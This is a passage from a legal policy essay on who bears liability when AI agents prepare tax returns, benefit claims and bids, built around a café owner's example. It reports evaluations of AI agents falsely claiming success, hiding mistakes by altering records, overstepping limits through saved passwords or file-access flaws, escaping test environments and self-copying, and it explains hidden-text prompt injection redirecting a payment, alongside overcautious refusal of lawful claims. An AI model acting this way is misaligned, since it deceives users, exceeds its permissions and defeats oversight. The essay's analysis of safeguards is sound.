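Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, suggest two ways to close gaps like this. One is to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The other is to change the test when an AI program does something that, for a person, would break a rule only if done knowingly or recklessly. The test would instead be whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

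Their example is a model that produces a false list of someone's crimes. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it does no research. They would therefore hold its designers liable for negligence. A user who publishes the list must also take reasonable steps to check it.

The argument for dropping the knowledge requirement is that the requirement exists to protect human freedom. People might keep quiet about public figures if any mistake could lead to a lawsuit. Software has no such freedom to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear.

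This argument is convincing for the software but less so for its user, who pays the penalty. A disabled claimant might give up a useful agent, or the benefit itself, if one invented figure could cost her three times the government's loss. The presumption of intention would suit time limits better. HMRC would have as long to recover the tax as if a bookkeeper had invented the log, without treating the café owner as a cheat.

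The requirement of reasonable care would add little to British tax penalties, which already depend on it, but it would change the False Claims Act much more. A clinic would be liable if it never tested its billing agent, whatever its managers believed, but not if it tested the agent properly.

Ayres and Balkin accept that models might eventually invent things so rarely that users could reasonably rely on them. Users and makers would then be less likely to be at fault when a model did invent something, so although better agents would cause fewer losses, a larger share of those losses would be nobody's fault.

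### Reporting success after a failure

In variant B, HMRC rejects the return, but the agent reports having filed it. In the closest published test, Anthropic asked its models to summarise a coding session in which the program had failed its tests and some features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, according to Digital Applied (2026). The rate was 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8, both later models.

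An agent may find it easier to report a rejected return honestly than a half-finished program, because a rejection is a clearer signal. But if HMRC rejected 2% of an agent's submissions and the agent misreported 4.6% of those rejections, about one return in 1,100 would be missing without the taxpayer's knowledge.

Existing law handles this failure fairly well. Penalties for late filing don't depend on what the taxpayer knew, and a British tribunal can excuse someone whom the agent convincingly misled. HMRC also has its own record of the rejection, which the agent can't change. HMRC could solve much of the problem by notifying the taxpayer as well as her software when it rejects a return.

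A harder case is an agent that tells a claimant it has sent her benefit claim when it hasn't. The benefits agency has received nothing, so it has no reason to contact her. It has also lost no money, so the rules on false claims don't apply, and she is left with whatever legal claim she has against the agent's maker. The false report harms her, but most of the rules described so far exist to protect others.

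### Hiding a mistake

Suppose that in March 2028 the agent compares the café owner's books with her return and finds the missing £1,000 from variant A. It changes the entry in her books from £7,200 to £6,200 to match the return, without telling her.

There is little evidence that current agents hide prohibited actions. Claw Times reports that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview did so in testing by altering records of code changes. Anthropic monitored a later model, Mythos 5.1, and found no evasion of oversight and no strategic deception over long tasks, although monitoring can miss successful concealment.

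The legal gap would still be serious, because the duty to tell HMRC about an innocent error begins only when the taxpayer discovers it. The café owner has not discovered the error, and if the agent is only a tool, it has no knowledge that a court could attribute to her.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) suggest several ways to decide what an AI system knows. One is to treat it as knowing any information it received while doing the task. Courts could also look at its written reasoning, or at evidence from researchers who study what happens inside models.

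Under the simplest of these rules, the agent knew about the £1,000 because it had the correct books when it misread them. This treats a misreading as knowledge, so a court would need evidence that the agent had noticed the difference, and the altered entry would provide it. But attributing this knowledge to the café owner would penalise her for failing to report something her agent had hidden from her. It would be fairer to let HMRC collect the tax and to treat the concealment as evidence against the agent's maker.

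Her one good protection is to keep her original till receipts or bank records where the agent can't edit them. Her accountant could then find the error by comparing them with the books.

### Acting outside the task

Gervais and Nay ran a second experiment on what agents do when something blocks them. They asked an agent to build a server program with a login system, and then obstructed it with missing software, locked files and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never substituted an easier goal. It rarely repeated a command that had failed, and usually tried another method, sometimes switching to a different programming language.

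This persistence makes agents useful, but it can also lead them to overstep limits. If HMRC's API stopped working on 31 January, the café owner's agent might find the password saved in her browser, sign in to HMRC's website and file there. That would complete her task but break HMRC's ban on automation tools, and HMRC might block her account.

While monitoring Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model breaking rules to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This rate is low, but a long job may take many completions if each one is a single response. If filing a return took 100 completions, each with a 0.01% risk, the agent would break a rule in about one return in 100. A partner company testing the model also saw it use a security flaw to read files outside its permitted area, which Anthropic considered a minor incident.

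Anthropic also acknowledges in the system card for the earlier Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sent emails without permission. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic web browsing and office settings and found it significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to do things such as making unauthorised transactions, deleting data or getting around controls.

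In a real incident in July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents got around their restrictions during internal security research and reached systems outside their test environment (eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*). They were research systems, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would do the same.

Criminal law would probably miss the café owner's case. The main offence in the Computer Misuse Act requires a person who knows that the access is unauthorised. She was asleep when the agent signed in, and the agent's maker may never have heard of her.

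Civil law is more likely to cover this misbehaviour, because the risk is foreseeable. A model developer that publishes a system card shows that it knows what its model sometimes does, so it can hardly claim in court that it could not have foreseen the same conduct. Gervais and Nay make the same argument about companies that use agents. They add that a company that refuses to test an agent in a high-risk setting may be wilfully blind, which courts can treat as knowledge. A developer could reply that a rate below 0.01% shows the risk was too small to be substantial, but that reply is weaker if a simple technical limit would have prevented the harm.

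Limits on what an agent can access or spend work better here than most legal rules. An agent can't use a saved password it can't reach, and a bank can refuse a payment above a fixed amount regardless of why the agent attempted it.

### Obeying instructions hidden in a document

AI agents read both instructions and documents as text, and can confuse the two. Suppose a fraudster emails the café owner an advertisement for a supplier, with white text on a white background that says HMRC has a new bank account and gives its number. She can't see this text, but her agent reads it and sends her £2,400 tax payment to the fraudster. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

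Models have become better at resisting it. According to its system card, Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a test by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings come from tests, but a real attacker can keep trying new wording and needs only a few agents to obey.

Unlike the other failures, this one has a human wrongdoer who knew what he was doing. The fraudster is guilty even though he deceived a machine, so the law on knowledge works here, but that doesn't help the café owner if nobody can find him. She still owes HMRC £2,400, and her bank may treat the payment as authorised if she had given the agent standing permission to make payments.

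The rules are more useful when the wrongdoer has to give a name. A rival caterer might hide a sentence in its bid telling the council's agent to rank that bid first. If someone finds the sentence, the council could reject the bid or take action against the caterer. The council could make the sentence much easier to find by converting every bid to plain text before its agent or any official reads it.

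A user who sues the maker could argue that prompt injection is a well-known risk. The maker would answer that no developer can yet block every attack, so its duty was to take reasonable precautions. The user might have a good case if the agent could change a payee's account number without asking her, but she would still have to overcome the usual obstacles to recovering purely financial loss.

### Testing each failure against the triggers

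The table covers cases where the user read the finished return, claim or bid with ordinary care and no one else was watching the agent.

| Failure | Did a person know or consciously take the risk? | Did the public body have notice? | Could the maker foresee it? | Would an ordinary check reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched facts | Usually not | No | Yes | Only if the document shows the assumption |
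| Invented evidence | Usually not | No | Yes | Only if the user knows the true facts |
| False report of success | No | Yes for a rejected return, no for a claim never sent | Yes | Yes, in the official account |
| Hidden mistake | No | No | Arguably | Only by comparison with original records |
| Acting outside the task | Usually not | Sometimes, from its access records | Yes | Often not |
| Hidden instructions | The attacker did | Usually not | Yes | No, if the text is invisible |

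Foreseeable risk is the only trigger present in nearly every row. It points mainly to the maker, whereas penalties for a false return or claim fall mainly on the user.

Agent failures are hardest for these rules to cover when the user has been careful and the false figure is believable. A user who never opens the document is usually careless, and British tax law can already penalise her for that.

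### Penalties on the user don't retrain the model

A penalty makes a human bookkeeper more careful next time. If the café owner pays £117 because her agent exaggerated, she may give clearer instructions or change products, but the model stays the same. Riedl and Desai explain that developers shape a model's behaviour by training it on examples of good answers, then adjusting it using ratings of its own answers. The penalty affects this training only if the developer learns of the failure and has a reason to act on it.

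O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to be loyal to their users only within the law, and to refuse unlawful orders or methods. They would have the law place duties directly on agents, without giving agents rights or treating them as legal persons. They argue by analogy that if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder, and could withdraw its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

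People would remain responsible. The paper suggests that the law could require developers to take reasonable care to make their agents law-following, and could hold users liable if they knowingly use an agent that isn't. It questions whether penalties after the event are enough, because unlawful conduct by an agent may be hard to detect, its cause hard to prove, and a company may not have the money to pay.

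Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, uses an example to show why design matters. The founder of a new company lets one agent gather market data, another design a product and a third prepare forecasts for investors, all without supervision. If the forecasts are too optimistic, a person in the agent's place might have committed fraudulent misrepresentation. Kolt notes that it is difficult to hold the founder liable for what the agents did, but that the agents will in practice either comply with the law or break it, whatever their legal status.

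A law-following agent should refuse to submit the invented mileage log or to report a rejected return as filed. It would help less with the van, because the correct business share is a matter of judgment. It would not prevent the £6,200 error, because an agent could follow the law and still misread a figure.

An overcautious agent can also do harm by refusing a lawful claim because the records are untidy, and people with untidy records are often the ones who most need help. If mileage records are missing, the agent would do better to ask the café owner for them, claim only what she can support and list what it left out.

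Telling agents to obey the law isn't enough alone. O'Keefe and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic already instruct their models to do so, but that it is unclear how well the models comply. Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows a company's instructions to assert things it knows to be false. If a tax software company told it to sound certain about every deduction, it might do so.

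The paper therefore proposes testing agents before anyone uses them in high-stakes settings, and allowing only those that reach a minimum score. It supports this most strongly for government agents and warns that badly designed approval rules could restrict innovation and personal liberty elsewhere. A narrow test for tax software would avoid much of this problem. HMRC already asks developers to run test cases before it recognises a product. It could add one case with missing mileage records and another in which its system rejects the return, and refuse to recognise an agent that invents a log in the first or reports success in the second.

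The paper also suggests that legislatures could let people recover purely financial losses caused by an agent's unlawful actions. This would remove one of the biggest obstacles to the café owner's claim against the maker and put the cost on a company that can change the agent. But she would still need evidence of what the agent did.

### Action logs

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act. This can be helpful evidence, for instance if the agent wrote that it had no mileage records and would estimate them. But O'Keefe and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not accurately reflect how a model reached its answer. After testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to check its models beyond reading their reasoning.

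A log of actions is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. For a tax return, it should record the model version, the user's instructions, each document the agent opened, every figure it entered and its source, what the user approved, and HMRC's reply. If a mileage figure had no source document, the source field would be blank, and the software could stop the claim automatically.

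The agent must not be able to edit this log, so separate software should write it and someone other than the agent should control the copy. HMRC's own record of a submission meets this condition, but it doesn't cover what happened before the agent contacted HMRC.

Logs would help most with false reports of success and actions outside the task, because the record would contradict the agent's account. They would help less with the van, where the log might accurately show that the agent assumed 90% business use, but someone would still have to decide whether that was reasonable. A log could also expose hidden instructions if it kept the full text the agent read, including words invisible on the page.

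Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could draw conclusions against a defendant who controlled an AI system but can't reconstruct what it did. Lee and colleagues advise companies to keep records of permissions, tests, approval steps and settings, since these can show that they supervised an agent properly.

The rule would be unfair if it applied to whoever happens to be in court, because the café owner may have no access to the maker's logs, and the maker may have deleted them before HMRC asks questions. The maker should have to keep the logs for as long as she has to keep her own records, until January 2033, and give her a copy she can read. If it doesn't, a court should draw the conclusion against the maker.

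As with medical billing software, a log can also be used as evidence against the firm that keeps it. Firms could then protect themselves by not keeping logs, so a legal duty to keep them is better than leaving the choice to each firm. The café owner needs only a summary of a few lines, covering which figures the agent estimated, which documents it couldn't find and whether HMRC accepted the return.

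## What if the user cannot be found, or thousands of agents err together?

Suppose the café owner dies on 10 March 2028 and the café closes. Her agent still has a valid token for her tax account. In early May it sends HMRC the last quarterly update of the tax year, filling in takings for the weeks after her death by copying the previous year's.

Most rules on returns, claims and contracts assume a living user whom an authority can question, bill or penalise. They also deal with one person's mistake at a time, which works poorly if thousands of people use the same agent.

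The law has long dealt with taxpayers who die. The café owner's personal representatives, who settle her estate, must pay the tax she owed. HMRC normally has four years from the end of the tax year in which she died to assess them. But the representatives can correct the May update only if they know the agent exists. If the café had been a company that was dissolved, HMRC could ask a court to restore it to the register, normally within six years of the dissolution, though the company might have no money.

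A user who has hidden or was never real is harder to deal with. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent an "orphan AI agent" when whoever deployed it has died, dissolved, become anonymous or never legally existed. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of design fiction, describes agents that carry on after their owners die because they run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single person can switch off. As fiction, it illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of it.

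Some experimental evidence suggests that software could spread without an owner. Blycha and colleagues describe a test by Anthropic's researchers in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines in a network in four of five trials. The researchers had made breaking in trivial, so the test provides little evidence about well-defended networks.

An invented person owes no tax, so the state loses money only when it pays a claim in that person's name. If an agent invents 50 claimants and obtains £600 for each, the public loses £30,000 unless someone finds whoever set up the agent. The best time to check a claimant's identity is therefore before the first payment.

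### Tying each agent to a legal person

Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), under which an agent could carry out significant transactions only if it was registered to an identified person or organisation. They compare this with the registration of companies, vehicles and ships, which doesn't prevent every harm but does identify someone to hold responsible. For the café owner, it might work like this:

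1. She proves her identity and registers the agent, and the register records her as its owner.
2. She sets a mandate in a form that software can apply. The agent may read her tax data and prepare a return, but must ask her before submitting it.
3. Each time the agent tries to act, separate software compares the action with the mandate, then allows it, refuses it or refers it to her.
4. The agent shows HMRC a digital credential, which HMRC's system checks before accepting anything.
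5. If she dies, the credential eventually expires or fails a required check-in, and HMRC's system turns the agent away.

However, the register couldn't show that she had read a return before approving it. The paper accepts that the system would record a careless approval as hers, and that a mandate doesn't settle what she should have foreseen if her agent harms an outsider. Its claims about preventing failures still rest on the system's design, and no results have yet been reported from the first large simulation.

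Estonia has a simpler plan for official "AI ID codes", which its prime minister backed in June 2026, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). A user could restrict an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, or acting up to a financial limit. DigiconAsia reports that enforcement, liability and the timetable remain unresolved.

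Identifying the user doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control. Even a liable user may be unable to pay. Kevin Werbach, whose proposal Blycha and colleagues discuss, would require a surety bond at the highest of three levels of registration. A bond is a third party's promise to pay, so it could compensate a public body even if the user had no money or had vanished.

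The algorithmic corporation that Arbel and colleagues propose could also pay from its own property, and a digital certificate would link each of its actions to its owners. But an owner could leave only £10 in its account, so the corporation would protect no one unless it held a minimum amount of money or insurance.

### Privacy, exclusion and evasion

A register of agents could become a record of people's private lives. AULA's public register would omit names and the contents of transactions, but a separate operator would keep a detailed record of what each agent did. As Blycha and colleagues argue, showing a limited mandate reveals less in each transaction than giving an agent full login details, but years of records could still reveal someone's income, debts and illnesses. The law would have to limit who could search these records and for how long.

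Registration could also exclude people who find it hard to prove their identity online, including some who most need an agent. A £100 bond would be a minor expense for an accountant but several days' food for a benefit claimant. A public body that requires registration should therefore make it free for personal use and keep another way to claim.

Dishonest users could get round the system by paying a stranger to register as the owner, or by having an agent pose as a person on an ordinary web page. Blycha and colleagues accept that determined participants could stay outside the system and that its benefits would grow with the share of agents registered.

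For British tax, full registration may add less than it would in an open market, because HMRC already knows whose account a token opens. A cheaper first step would be to cancel tokens when the account holder dies. The Tell Us Once service already lets families report a death to several government departments at once, and HMRC could use that report to cut off the agent's access.

### Why thousands of returns could share one error

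Bookkeepers make different mistakes because their training and habits differ. But copies of an AI agent have the same model and usually the same instructions from the maker, so similar records can lead them to the same wrong answer. Rival products built on that model may also make the error. Asking another copy to check the return may not help, because it may apply the same rule incorrectly.

Suppose 200,000 people file with the same agent. It claims the flat mileage allowance for their vehicles, but if the records list fuel separately, it wrongly deducts the fuel as well. This affects 2% of the returns and understates the tax on each by an average of £150:

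- 200,000 returns × 2% = 4,000 wrong returns
- 4,000 returns × £150 = £600,000 of missing tax

HMRC would struggle to notice this. The missing tax averages only £3 per return across all 200,000 returns. If HMRC checked 50 returns at random, it would have about a 36% chance of finding no errors. On average it would find one, which would probably look like a single taxpayer's mistake.

Looking for the rest could cost more than the tax is worth. If each check cost £100, checking every return would cost £20 million. Even if HMRC knew which 4,000 returns were wrong, it would spend £400,000 to recover £600,000.

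Many of the taxpayers might also have a good excuse. Someone could read her return carefully, recognise the mileage and the fuel, and not know that the rules forbid claiming both. If a tribunal thought she had taken reasonable care, she would owe the £150 and interest but no penalty. The same reasoning could spare nearly all 4,000 people a penalty, even though the agent had made a basic error.

Errors could also be concentrated in one year. If a faulty update affected every return in one year out of 50, the average error rate would still be 2%, but the missing tax in that year would be £30 million. An insurer would find this harder to cover than scattered mistakes, because all the claims would arrive together.

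*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) mentions a related risk that language models could invent material and so produce many complicated but incorrect applications. The paper doesn't measure how often models share errors, so the 2% used here is only an assumption.

### Penalise the taxpayers or make the maker fix it?

The table compares four responses to the fuel error. The charge on the maker is hypothetical, because HMRC has no general power to charge software companies for their customers' mistakes.

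| Response | Result in the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise each taxpayer | At most £45 each, or £180,000 in total | Careful taxpayers owe nothing, and the agent stays the same |
| Recall the software | Stops new errors while the maker fixes the agent | Could leave 200,000 people without software near a deadline |
| Correct the returns | Could recover most of the £600,000 | Depends on good records and on users responding |
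| Charge the maker £25 per wrong return | £100,000 towards the public cost | Could discourage the maker from reporting errors |

Correcting the returns should come first. The maker can search its logs for returns that claimed both mileage and fuel, which HMRC may not be able to do if it sees only total expenses. The maker could then tell HMRC, prepare an amended return for each customer and ask the customer to approve it. A taxpayer can normally amend a return until a year after the filing deadline, and can still report an underpayment after that.

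The maker's notice would also trigger the taxpayer's duty to tell HMRC about an innocent error. The maker should therefore send it to the user herself, because her agent might treat it as a routine software update and not pass it on.

A recall makes sense if the agent is still producing wrong returns. HMRC can already withdraw a product's access to its APIs, but if it did so on 30 January, the late returns this caused could outnumber the wrong ones it prevented. HMRC would do better to block only claims that include mileage, or to extend the deadline for affected customers.

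The maker shouldn't have to pay the missing tax, because its customers owed that tax anyway. But it could fairly be charged for finding and correcting the errors, much as a carmaker pays to repair a recalled car. The charge should be lower if the maker reports the problem promptly. It should also apply to errors that make people overpay, or makers would have a reason to build agents that leave out doubtful but lawful claims.

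### Evidence of surges in government services

Agents can also cause trouble when every submission is lawful. RadicalxChange's *building the canals before the flood* describes a go-kart track whose lease was under threat. Its supporters used AI to help make 3,682 submissions to the council, almost all in favour of the track. The submissions totalled 345,000 words, which the operator said would take staff 45 days to read. They averaged only about 94 words each, so the burden came from their number.

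Schmitz and colleagues call this kind of surge "agentic flooding", which they define as an AI-driven rise in the number or complexity of requests that puts a service under substantial strain. Their definition of an agent includes even an ordinary chatbot with web search. In a study published in August 2026, they looked for cases in 12 countries and found 84 possible ones in 11 of them.

The researchers used language models to suggest 2,288 services that might be affected and to gather evidence on most of them. The first author then reviewed the results. To be included, a case had to meet three conditions:

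- There was a plausible way for AI to make requests easier.
- There was evidence that the requests had changed.
- An official or another reputable source had attributed the change to AI.

Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, while the other 26 relied only on outside sources such as news reports. In 87% of cases, AI cheaply produced legal-sounding text, which people usually still submitted themselves. In half the cases, requests became both more numerous and more complicated. For example, some German social courts largely attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

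The study makes a reasonable case that AI is adding to the work of some public services, but it can't show how much. Only 25 cases have figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Officials can recognise AI-written letters more easily than forms completed by an agent, so the study may miss filings like those the café owner's agent makes. It may also include cases where officials blamed AI for a rise that had another cause.

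The paper also offers a matrix of 13 factors for judging which services are at risk. Five concern how likely a surge is:

- what agents can do
- how many people can use them
- how easily agents can use the service
- how much effort a request used to take
- how much a successful request is worth

The other eight concern the damage. They include how easily the service can handle extra work, how much work the law requires for each request, and whether its budget assumes that many eligible people won't apply.

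Schmitz and colleagues think courts and tax administration could be among the services most at risk. Ordinary tax returns have some protection because each person normally files only one a year, but appeals are more exposed. A columnist in Computer Weekly estimated that an agent could write and submit a council tax appeal for about 12p. The researchers based the matrix on theory and earlier surges, and haven't yet tested whether it predicts new ones.

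### Who pays when everyone is entitled to ask?

Nobody is at fault if 100,000 people use agents to claim a £1,000 benefit they have always been entitled to. The state must find another £100 million, but it had no right to keep that money. Some benefit budgets depend on some eligible people not claiming. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for instance, bases its budgets on past take-up, according to Schmitz and colleagues.

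The quickest way to reduce requests is to make them harder or more expensive to submit. Governments did this in 14 of the study's 84 cases. Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from submitting to a public consultation, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests.

Fees can also deter people with good cases. After Britain introduced fees for employment tribunals in 2013, claims fell by about two-thirds. The UK Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they prevented access to justice. A fee on benefit appeals would have a similar problem. A company that files thousands of appeals for a share of the winnings could treat a £20 fee as a business cost, while a claimant with no savings might give up a good case.

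Requiring people to attend appointments in person may exclude those who are ill, and AI can now get past many of the puzzles that websites use to keep software out. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) warns that governments may start rationing services in new ways without thinking through the effects.

There are less harmful limits. A form with short, separate questions would stop an agent from sending 4,000 pages, and a limit on repeat claims would stop one person from sending hundreds. Limiting repeat claims would need reliable identity checks, which is a better reason for registration than tracing every mistake. But that limit wouldn't have helped the council if each go-kart submission came from a different supporter. The council could have used software to group similar submissions, so staff could read the distinct arguments and check a sample of the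 rest.

Governments can also target businesses that profit from a surge in filings. The Netherlands changed its rules so that companies could no longer collect fees on certain objections to property valuations. Homeowners could still object, but the companies had less reason to file in bulk.

Loosemore (2026), in *The end to governing in prose*, proposes a larger change, in which the government, with people's consent, would use information it already holds to offer them what they seem to be owed and ask them to correct any mistakes. Many public services assume that a person who makes the effort to write a claim probably needs help, but an agent removes that effort. The change would also help people who never apply, including those without an agent.

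It would also make the government responsible for more of the figures. If its system offered 4,000 people £150 too much, they would all have the same error without having claimed anything. The government should then correct its records at its own expense.
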